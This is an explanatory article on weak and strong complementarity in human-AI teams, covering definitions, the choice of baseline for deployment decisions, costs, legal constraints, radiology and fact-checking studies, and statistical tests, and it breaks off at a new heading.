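# Strong and weak complementarity as benchmarks for human-AI teams

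## What do weak and strong complementarity mean?

Human-AI complementarity is the possibility that a person and an AI system do a task better together than separately. It matters to anyone deciding how to use an AI system that is good but makes mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the examples of doctors who use predicted hospital readmissions to plan care and judges who see an estimate of a defendant's chance of reoffending before deciding on bail. The doctor and the judge still make the final decisions, and whether the AI improves those decisions depends on the baseline.

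Weak complementarity requires a person using the AI to do better than the person alone. Strong complementarity requires the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The gap between the two standards is wide in practice, because a pair can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

### Three scores from one experiment

To apply both standards, researchers use a three-arm comparison, which measures the accuracy of the human alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the team (T) on the same task. A team here is a human and an AI system that together produce one final answer. Either can make the final choice, but usually the human does. This was true of more than 95% of the systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments.

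The two standards are then two inequalities:

- Weak complementarity: T > H
- Strong complementarity: T > max(H, A)

The expression max(H, A) is the larger of the two solo scores. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the strong standard as two conditions, T > H and T > A, which they call "human augmentation" and "AI augmentation". The two versions are equivalent, since a team that beats the larger score beats both, but separating the conditions shows that the strong standard adds the comparison with the AI.

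Accuracy is the most common measure, but when the score is an error, lower is better and the inequalities reverse. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity this way, using losses for the human, the AI and the team, and treats it as a yes-or-no property. Other papers report the size of the gap. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on stock ordering with a large language model, measures the effect as the team's score minus that of the better solo arm. The team scored 0.534 against 0.484, a gain of about 10%. "Alone" in that study means without the other party but still with tools, since both the people in the human-only arm and the language model in the AI-only arm worked from the output of an operations-research algorithm.

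### What the definitions imply

Any team that achieves strong complementarity achieves weak complementarity as well. The reverse holds only sometimes, and which member is better decides it.

If the human performs at least as well as the AI (H ≥ A), then max(H, A) equals H, and the inequalities for weak and strong complementarity are identical. Any team that outperforms the human therefore also outperforms the AI.

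When the AI is better than the human, a team that scores between H and A meets the weak standard but not the strong one. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that in many studies people with AI assistance outperform people without it mainly because the AI is more accurate than they are. Participants could improve simply by accepting every AI recommendation. Steyvers and Kumar ask why a human should be involved at all in that case, unless law or ethics requires it. Campagner and colleagues list the same rule among the ways of combining two judgments and call it "full automation". Under this rule T equals A, so the team achieves weak complementarity whenever A is larger than H, even though the human has contributed nothing to the answer.

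Copying does not have to be total, either. Imagine a person who accepts the AI's answer on a random fraction q of the cases, paying no attention to which cases they are, and answers the rest unaided. On average that person scores

T = H + q(A − H)

which is a weighted average of the two solo scores. If the AI is better, every value of q above zero yields weak complementarity. No value of q yields strong complementarity, because an average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same observation about the simple average: if teams performed that way, a team better than both its members could never exist.

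So what does a team have to do to get past the better member? The definitions of Campagner and colleagues give an exact answer. They sort every case by three facts: whether the human's own answer was right, whether the AI's answer was right, and whether the final answer was right. Subtract H from T, and all the cases on which the human and the team were both right cancel out. What is left is the share of cases that the team got right and the human got wrong, minus the share that the human got right and the team got wrong. Subtracting A from T works the same way. If the team always settles on one of the two answers in front of it, the differences become:

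- T − H = the share of cases where the team took the AI's answer over a wrong human one, minus the share where it took the AI's answer over a right one
- T − A = the share of cases where the team kept the human's answer against a wrong AI, minus the share where it kept the human's answer against a right AI

(With more than two options on offer the team can also hit on an answer that neither member first proposed, which adds a term to each line.)

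The first line covers the advice people accept, and the second covers the advice they reject. Weak complementarity requires the accepted advice to do more good than harm. When the AI is the better member, strong complementarity requires the human to overrule the AI and to be right more often than wrong when doing so. Someone who always copies the AI never overrules it, so the second difference is zero and the team can't meet the strong standard.

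### One AI, three tasks

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment that illustrates this with numbers. It is a convenient example because the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the people's varied. The 225 participants, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each labeled 30 items of one kind. Some told fake hotel reviews from real ones, some classified satellite images, and some identified bird species. For each task, one group worked unaided, a second saw the AI's answer, and a third saw the AI's answer and, on ten of the items, a "behavior description", a note on how accurate the AI was for that type of item.

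The researchers used mock AI outputs and set the number of errors so that every participant saw 22 correct answers out of 30. This fixes the AI's accuracy, A, at 73%.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that on the hotel reviews, unaided people scored 55% and teams scored 69%. Weak complementarity therefore holds by 14 points, but strong complementarity fails by 4, since anyone who accepted the AI's answer every time would have scored 73%. Participants sometimes overruled the AI, and on balance this made them wrong on about four more reviews in every hundred. Their gain over the unaided group is also not evidence that they judged well when to trust the AI, because a person who took its answer on a random 78% of the reviews would, by the formula above, have reached 69%. The participants may well have been more selective than that, but we can't tell from these three scores.

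The bird task gave a different result. Unaided people scored 81% and teams scored 90%. People were the better member here, and in that case a team that meets either standard meets both. The evidence is weaker than those scores suggest, though. With about 25 people in each group, Cabrera and colleagues put the gain over unaided people at between 0 and 16 points (a 95% confidence interval), with a p value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. They found this gain only in the group that saw the behavior descriptions; seeing the AI's answer without them brought no significant improvement.

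On the satellite images, people scored around 90% alone, and neither form of help made a significant difference. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that the team met even the weak standard on this task.

H, A and T have to be measured on the same set of cases, or the comparison is meaningless. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, which described the sort of system they wanted to simulate. Its accuracy was lower on the 30 items participants saw, because those deliberately included a large share of cases the AI got wrong. If 90% were used as the value of A, the bird teams would only have tied with the AI and would not have shown strong complementarity.

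### Where the words come from

The adjectives "weak" and "strong" come from psychological research on groups made up entirely of people. Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013) credit them to Larson in *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, and say he refined Hackman's earlier account of what groups gain from interaction. A group achieves weak synergy when it does better than its average member, and strong synergy when it does better than its best member. Meslec and Curşeu (2013) define the two terms the same way in *Too close or too far hurts*.

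Curşeu and colleagues gave first-year students ten problems built around well-known errors of reasoning, first individually and then in 176 small groups. They calculated weak synergy by subtracting the members' average individual score from the group's score, and strong synergy by subtracting the highest individual score instead. Individuals averaged 4.38 out of 10 and groups averaged 5.13, so the groups on average achieved weak synergy. They did not, on average, outperform their best member.

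Human groups can fail to meet even the weak standard. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) had 48 groups of students imagine a plane crash in the far north of Canada and rank twelve objects by their usefulness for survival. On average, the groups performed slightly worse than their average member and much worse than their best one.

Bansal and colleagues argued that researchers should aim for "complementary performance", meaning a team that outperforms both the solo human and the solo AI. They tabulated seven earlier studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. In all seven, the explanations had helped the team to beat the human, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the team 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. In another, on predicting house prices,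 the average error was $331,000 for people, $232,000 for the team and $200,000 for the model. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, use the similar term "complementary team performance" for a level that neither party can attain individually. In this usage, plain "complementarity" already means strong complementarity, and weak complementarity has no name of its own.

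Vaccaro and colleagues borrowed the adjectives "weak" and "strong" from psychologists, then later dropped them. The May 2024 preprint of their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), uses "strong synergy" for a team that beats both the human and the AI, and "weak synergy" for a team that beats only one of them. Beating only the human is one specific kind of weak synergy.

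A referee for *Nature Human Behaviour* objected to the second term, according to the journal's published *Peer Review Information*. If most of the "weak complementarity" in the data came from a stronger AI improving a weaker human's performance, the referee wrote, then "Technically this is true of using Google too", and of word processors and Photoshop. The referee understood synergy to require that both parties benefit, and an AI gains nothing from a team that does worse than the AI alone. The referee suggested "augmentation" instead. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed, and their article, published in October 2024, uses "human augmentation" for T > H and "human-AI synergy" for the strong standard.

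This vocabulary is now widely used. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do research, distinguishes augmentation from synergy in the same way. Campagner and colleagues treat "synergy" and "complementarity" as synonyms, and both words, when unqualified, now normally refer to the strong standard.

### Three meanings of "weak"

Given this history, "weak" complementarity could mean that a team does better than the human alone, better than the average member, or better than one party but not both. A team can meet one of these definitions and fail another. On the hotel reviews, the human scored 55% alone and the AI scored 73%, an average of 64%, so a team at 60% would beat the human but not the average. On the birds, the human scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%, an average of 77%, so a team at 79% would beat the average and the AI but not the human.

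The table sets these two invented teams beside the two real ones.

| H | A | T | Beats the human alone | Beats the average member | Beats one party but not both | Beats both (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 73% | 60% (invented) | yes | no | yes | no |
| 55% | 73% | 69% (hotel reviews) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 81% | 73% | 79% (invented) | no | yes | yes | no |
| 81% | 73% | 90% (birds) | yes | yes | no | yes |

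The invented team at 79% is a problem because it shows weak synergy under two of the three meanings, even though the person would have done better without the AI. The last row is also odd under the "not both" meaning, because a team that meets the strong standard automatically fails the weak one.

In the experiments above, teams are classified the same way under the first two meanings, because all seven teams that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, as well as the hotel-review teams, did better than the midpoint between the human and the AI. The classifications would differ for teams that improve only slightly on a weak human or fall just short of a strong one.

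The term "strong" doesn't have this problem, because beating the better member of a two-member team means beating both. From here on, weak complementarity means only that T > H, regardless of which member is better.

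## Which baseline should a deployment decision use?

The sensible baseline for a human-AI team is the best alternative that the organization could actually adopt, because that is what it gives up by choosing the team. It could instead leave the work to its staff, hand it to the AI, or spend the money elsewhere.

A deployment decision should compare the team only with alternatives the organization could adopt. If the only alternative is staff working unaided, the team needs to beat H, so weak complementarity is enough. If the organization could also run the AI by itself, the team has to beat A as well, so it needs strong complementarity. Where only doctors may give a diagnosis, for example, assisted doctors need to beat only unaided doctors, even if the AI alone outperforms every doctor.

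Vaccaro and colleagues take a similar position. They consider the comparison with the human alone useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and where the AI does not align with human values. In other cases, they argue, most people assume that a combined system should beat both the human alone and the AI alone, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

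Using the human alone can also be infeasible. A platform that receives millions of posts a day can't have people read them all, so a high H would not help it. There are also tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave these out of their meta-analysis because they have no solo scores. For those tasks, the baseline is whatever the organization does now, which may be nothing.

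A human-AI team that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone may still not be the best option to deploy, because comparing only those three can leave out other arrangements. For example, a clinic that pays for an AI second opinion could perhaps have paid a second doctor instead.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

The table applies the principle to four common decisions.

| Decision | What happens otherwise | What the team must beat |
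|---|---|---|
| Giving staff an AI tool where the rules bar automation | Staff do the work unaided | The human alone (T > H) |
| Choosing between a team and full automation | Staff do the work unaided, or the AI does it alone | Both (T > max(H, A)) |
| Adding a human check to an automated process | The AI carries on alone | The AI alone (T > A) |
| Judging whether access to a model makes people more capable | The same people work without it | The human alone (T > H) |

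The third row matches neither standard exactly, because the team can beat the AI and still do worse than a person. Suppose a company labels images with an AI that scores 73%. Having people check its labels would raise this to 79%, while people working from scratch would score 81%. If a check takes a few seconds and labeling takes a minute, the company may be unable to afford people to label every image, and checking still improves on the AI alone. But if checking takes as long as labeling, people could do all the labeling for the same money, so the human alone becomes a feasible alternative and scores higher than the team.

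The fourth row covers evaluations of risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomized trial of whether a language model helps novices carry out laboratory work that could be used for harm as well as good. Language models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure whether a novice can get the right advice from the model and then follow it by hand. The baseline is therefore a novice without the model. If novices with the model did worse than the model does on a written test, that would not show that the risk is low.

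### What each extra correct answer costs

Accuracy is only part of the comparison, because a team uses human time and full automation mostly doesn't. Vaccaro and colleagues encourage researchers to report completion time and financial cost alongside accuracy.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, the human alone scores 80% and the AI alone 88%. A person spends 10 minutes on each case, with or without the AI's help, and earns $60 an hour, so each case costs $10 in labor. Running the AI costs nothing in this example. The table gives the results for a team that scores 90% and for one that scores 86%.

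| Arrangement | Correct answers | Compared with the human alone | Compared with the AI alone | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 8,000 | | −800 | $100,000 |
| AI alone | 8,800 | +800 | | $0 |
| Team at 90% | 9,000 | +1,000 | +200 | $100,000 |
| Team at 86% | 8,600 | +600 | −200 | $100,000 |

The team at 90% meets the strong standard. If the rules bar automation, it is an easy choice because it produces 1,000 more correct answers than the human alone for the same labor cost. If the organization could automate, the team's advantage shrinks to 200 more correct answers than the AI alone, which cost $100,000, or $500 each.

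Whether $500 is a good price depends on the task. It would be cheap for catching a cancer and absurd for sorting holiday photos. In general, if c is the labor cost per case and v is the value of one more correct answer, the team is worth having instead of the AI alone when

v > c / (T − A)

Here, each correct answer the team adds costs $10 divided by 0.02, or $500. The smaller the team's lead over the AI, the higher this cost. A team can therefore achieve strong complementarity, with excellent statistical evidence, and still not be worth the money.

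The team at 86% meets only the weak standard. Where automation is possible, using the team instead of the AI alone would cost the organization $100,000 more and produce 200 more errors. Where it is not, the same team gets 600 more cases right than unaided staff at no extra labor cost, so rejecting it because it falls short of the AI would be a mistake. The rule against automation then adds $100,000 in costs and 200 errors. Some people will accept this so that someone is accountable for each decision, and knowing the figures helps them judge whether the rule is justified.

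The assumption about time matters as much as the accuracy figures. If the AI's help halved the time per case, the team at 86% would be more accurate than the human alone and $50,000 cheaper, and the team at 90% would cost $250 for each correct answer gained over the AI. An AI tool that left accuracy unchanged would fail both standards but could still be worth buying for the time it saved.

### What the law allows

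Law affects the choice of baseline mainly by ruling out options. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refused loan is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

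So Article 22 does not always rule out the AI alone as a baseline. A lender whose customers have consented may automate its decisions as long as a person reviews the ones that customers contest, and that arrangement is then the baseline for its assisted loan officers. A lender that can't rely on any exception has to involve a person, so its baseline is unaided loan officers.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force",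 The National Law Review, July 2026).

Neither article contains an accuracy comparison. A human overseer who makes a system's decisions slightly worse could still satisfy Article 14, because the article's purpose is to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight also doesn't require a person to decide every case. An automated process that someone monitors can be a lawful alternative, and when it is, its score belongs in the comparison.

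Medical regulation in the United States comes closer to naming a baseline. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on reader studies for computer-assisted detection, which is software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. The usual comparison in that guidance is between clinicians reading with the software and clinicians reading without it, which is the test for weak complementarity. This test suits the products on the market. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI tools the FDA has approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician instead of working autonomously. But a device can pass this test even if its own readings are better than those of the clinicians it assists.

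### Splitting the cases

The arrangements discussed so far handle every case the same way. An organization can also send some cases to the AI and others to a person, which can outperform a team that meets the strong standard.

Suppose the AI in the 10,000-case example also reports its confidence. It gets 94% right on the 8,000 cases where it reports high confidence and 64% right on the other 2,000, so its overall accuracy is still 88%. The human gets 80% right on both groups. If the AI handles the high-confidence cases and the human handles the rest without help, they get 7,520 + 1,600 = 9,120 right. That is 120 more than the team at 90%, and labor costs $20,000 instead of $100,000. The split gets 320 more cases right than the AI alone, at $62.50 per additional correct answer.

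The result depends heavily on how well people do on the cases that are hard for the AI. If they get only 65% of those cases right, the split gains just 20 correct answers over the AI alone, at a cost of $1,000 each. An organization cannot tell from H, A and T which situation it is in, so it has to measure human accuracy separately on the cases where the AI is confident and the cases where it is not.

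### Who should read which X-ray?

Agarwal and colleagues did this for chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and drew the cases from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It takes only the image as input, so only the radiologists could use the clinical history.

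The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 different patients, 15 under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they could forget the AI's earlier predictions. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third versions let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI.

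Definitive tests don't exist for most chest conditions, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to give a probability for each finding, and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The main results held under several other ways of constructing the reference standard, including one that kept only cases where the panel's verdict was clear.

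The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided judgments with the AI's predictions outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so a team had room to do better than the AI alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, so on average they failed to meet even the weak standard. The clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

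The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been uncertain and reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. First, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that fitted best, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own reading 0.88. Someone combining the evidence correctly would give both a weight of 1. This mistake alone could not have made anyone worse off, because moving part of the way toward a better answer is still an improvement.

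The radiologists' second mistake, which can do harm, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they had just examined. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and judges it harmless, and the AI then gives a 40% chance of disease. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds much less than independent evidence would, and may even be lower than one would expect given the shadow. A radiologist who treats it as independent becomes more worried when the correct response may be to worry less. In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring this overlap implied a change in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI's predictions did make radiologists less accurate.

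Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions. The results for workload were more favorable in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality stayed the same.

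Those figures come from working practice rather than an experiment, but they compare the hospital with AI to the hospital before AI, so they can't show whether the AI alone, or a split, would have done better. Mortality is also an imprecise measure of reading quality, because many missed or mistaken diagnoses will not show up in it. The stable speed suggests that the extra volume did not come from reading each scan faster.

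Agarwal and colleagues next used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to work out whether it was best read by the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's predictions. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10, roughly what they had paid, and the AI's at zero. They then varied the cost of a missed diagnosis and found the cheapest arrangement for each value, counting both labor and errors.

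For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI alone should take almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and most of those to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's predictions. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the split with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case. Assisted reading, which most approved products are intended for, is rarely the best choice for an X-ray.

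This finding reflects how these radiologists used the predictions. When the researchers repeated the calculation for an imaginary reader who combines the evidence correctly, a much larger share of cases went to assisted reading once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, 21% of cases went to the AI alone, because that reader would always have made the same decision as the AI on those cases. Better training might move real radiologists toward that result, but the experiment did not test this.

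The calculation also calls for caution because it considers one condition at a time and CheXpert dates from 2019. Radiologists might read differently if they knew that only the difficult cases were reaching them. The AI did only one part of a radiologist's job, so its advantage on these predictions doesn't mean that a hospital could run without radiologists. Which team member is better also depends on the radiologist, since an AI that outperforms 78% of them is the weaker member when it works with one of the others.

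A hospital that isn't allowed to automate any readings can't use this split, but it can still choose which predictions to show radiologists. The results support showing the AI's confident all-clears and hiding its uncertain predictions, since radiologists did worse with the uncertain ones than with no AI prediction.

### Designing a split for fact-checking

Measuring every possible split by experiment would be hopeless, because there are too many of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a way to predict the results of splits that they had not tried. It starts with an AI that gives a probability x that a statement is true. The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are in fact true. The method then has three steps:

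1. Show people the AI's probability for many statements and measure how often they classify the statements correctly at each level. Call this V(x).
2. Work out the accuracy of the AI alone at each level. If it always picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x).
3. Automate the statements for which max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and send the others to a person.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. If that holds, V(x) is the only information about human behavior needed to predict how a given split will perform. V(x) already includes the effects of any bias and of any drop in effort when the AI seems sure.

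To measure V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 online participants, who could look things up, to judge 30 statements each from a database built on Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI when it rated a statement at 50%, getting 62% of those statements right while the AI alone could only have guessed. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. They trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

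The best split was therefore to automate everything outside the range from 33% to 69%. The researchers tested this split and four other arrangements on new participants. The table gives each arrangement's accuracy and average human time per statement, counting automated statements as zero. The researchers calculated the figures for the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
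|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person sees the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person sees one of three levels (a "stoplight") | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI takes the confident cases, person alone does the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI takes the confident cases, person sees the AI's probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The right baseline depends on the options available. If a person must make every decision, the baseline is the unassisted person's 68.9%, and showing people the AI's probability clearly improves on it by about 3.5 points. The three-level stoplight does equally well, so a simple display is enough. If the only alternative is full automation, the baseline is the AI alone, which scores a point higher than the assisted person and takes no human time. The team therefore meets the weak standard but not the strong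 one.

When the work can be split between people and the AI, the best split is 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). At $60 an hour, as in the earlier example, checking 10,000 statements this way would cost about $3,300 and produce 160 more correct answers than the AI alone, or about $21 per additional correct answer. Having people check every statement with the AI's help would cost about $7,400 and produce 100 fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

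Almost all of the gain comes from choosing who handles which statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they receive added 0.2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and took an average of four more seconds per statement. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with the participants' own reported probabilities reached only 75.3%, so a more elaborate way of combining them would have had little left to gain.

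The method's predictions for all five arrangements fell within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people working alone, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people, which the method doesn't take into account.

The two studies reached different conclusions about when to show people the AI's predictions. In radiology, uncertain predictions did harm, and the best policy was usually to withhold them. In fact-checking, the best policy was to show the AI's probability on every statement that a person handled, though this made little difference. One plausible explanation is that the radiologists and CheXpert worked from the same image, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, and the correlation between unaided participants'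 judgments and GPT-4o's was low (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Before copying either policy, an organization would need to find out which of these situations its own staff are in.

The best split between people and AI also changes when the AI does. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best design would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate combines the new model's probabilities with the old measurements of human behavior, so it assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it. If it is right, the 1.6 points that justified paying for human fact-checkers in 2024 have almost disappeared, and an organization still relying on the 2024 comparison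 would be measuring against an alternative that is no longer the best available.

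## How is each kind of complementarity tested in an experiment?

An experiment only estimates H, A and T from a limited number of people and cases, so a team can score two points above the AI by luck. Researchers therefore test a claim of complementarity against the null hypothesis that the team has no such advantage. They reject the null hypothesis only if their data would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

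For weak complementarity, the null hypothesis is T ≤ H, which is tested with one comparison between the team and the human. For strong complementarity, the null hypothesis is that T ≤ H or T ≤ A, because either would make the claim false. Rejecting it takes two tests, one against the human and one against the AI, and the team has to perform significantly better in both.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) makes the two comparisons separately for software that helps people find arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. The researchers subtracted each participant's unaided score from that participant's score with the software and tested whether the average difference was zero. They then repeated the test with the AI's score, a single number, in place of the unaided scores.

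Each analysis had only eight or nine participants, so the researchers also ran a permutation test. If the software made no difference, each participant's change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With eight people, there are 256 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the changes, and the test counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

### Two tests that must both succeed

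The test of whether a team (T) outperforms both the human alone (H) and the AI alone (A) is called an intersection-union test, because the claim is an intersection (T > H and T > A) and the null hypothesis is a union (T ≤ H or T ≤ A).

Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because any single success would count as a finding. A researcher who tests a useless drug on 20 symptoms, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, will find one false effect on average.

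To show strong complementarity, the team must beat both the human and the AI in separate tests. If the team is really no better than the AI, a false claim requires the test against the AI to succeed by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the team to pass the test against the human as well can't raise that rate. The same holds if the team is no better than the human, so the overall error rate stays at or below 5% with both tests at the ordinary level. Berger proved the general result in 1982, according to *Familial inference* (2022). *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason, that the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the null hypothesis wrongly.

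Requiring the team to beat both the human and the AI in separate tests lowers power, the chance of detecting a real advantage. If the human and the AI both score 80%, the team scores 90% and each arm has 200 decisions, each test has an 80% chance of succeeding, but both succeed only about 67% of the time. (It would be 64% if the tests were independent, but they share the team's data.) Raising the chance that both succeed to 80% takes about 250 decisions per arm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives the general rule that when all tests must succeed, the power should be adjusted and the significance level left unchanged.

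The test can also be overcautious. If the team, the human and the AI were all equally good and the two tests were independent, both tests would give a false alarm at the same time only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%). *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) makes this point about such tests in general. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* notes that researchers may loosen the individual tests to make up for the lost power. That would be a mistake when the team is far ahead of the human. The test against the human then succeeds almost every time, so the overall false alarm rate depends almost entirely on the test against the AI, and loosening that test raises it.

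### How many decisions each test takes

Most of the extra cost of the strong standard comes from the size of the team's lead over the AI. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs roughly this many independent decisions in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In the earlier example, with H at 80%, A at 88% and T at 90%, showing that the team beats the human takes about 200 decisions per arm, while showing that it beats the AI takes about 3,800. The team's lead over the AI is a fifth of its lead over the human, which alone would multiply the required sample size by 25. The actual factor is about 19 because scores closer to 100% vary a little less.

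The next table keeps H and A fixed and varies the team's accuracy.

| Team's accuracy | Decisions per arm to show T > H | Decisions per arm to show T > A |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 250 | 16,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 3,800 |
| 92% | 130 | 880 |
| 94% | 90 | 350 |

A researcher who plans for the weak test and stops at 200 decisions has only about a 9% chance of showing that the team, at 90% accuracy, beats the AI. The researcher will most likely report that the team improved on the human but not on the AI, when it actually improved on both. A failed strong test in a small study is therefore little evidence that strong complementarity is absent, and readers should check the confidence interval for T − A before drawing a conclusion.

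Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with a language model's. The AI beat the people by 19 points, but the best combination beat the AI by only 0.4 points, and the researchers estimated the study's power to detect a gain that small at 5.4%.

The researcher can reduce the number of team decisions needed in two ways. The first is to run the AI on many thousands of cases, which is usually cheap, and so estimate A almost exactly. The team arm then needs about 1,800 decisions instead of 3,800. The second is to compare the team and the AI on the same cases, where only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and the team overrules the AI on 6% of cases, correctly on 4% and wrongly on 2%. About 1,200 cases are then enough to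 show the two-point lead. If the team overrules the AI more often for the same net gain, more cases are needed.

### Taking the larger of two noisy scores

Many papers report strong complementarity as a single number, the team's score minus the better of the two solo scores. This estimate is biased downward because the better solo score tends to be an overestimate. Suppose the human and the AI both have a true accuracy of 70%, and the experiment measures each on 200 cases. Each observed score will typically be about three points above or below 70%, and the larger of the two will average about 71.8%. A team whose true accuracy is also 70% would then appear, on average, 1.8 points worse than its better member. With 15 cases each, the larger score would average about 76.7%.

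This bias makes real gains look smaller but doesn't produce false claims of success. It matters when the two members are close in accuracy. If their true accuracies are 80% and 88%, the better member nearly always scores higher on 200 cases, and the bias falls to about 0.02 points. Testing the team against each member separately avoids the problem, because the researcher doesn't have to decide which member is better. A researcher who wants one number can choose the baseline from a pilot study and measure the gain on new data.

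The opposite bias appears when an experiment tries several versions of the team and reports the best. The best score is partly due to luck, so the gain looks too large. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance which version will count.

### Which human is "the human alone"?

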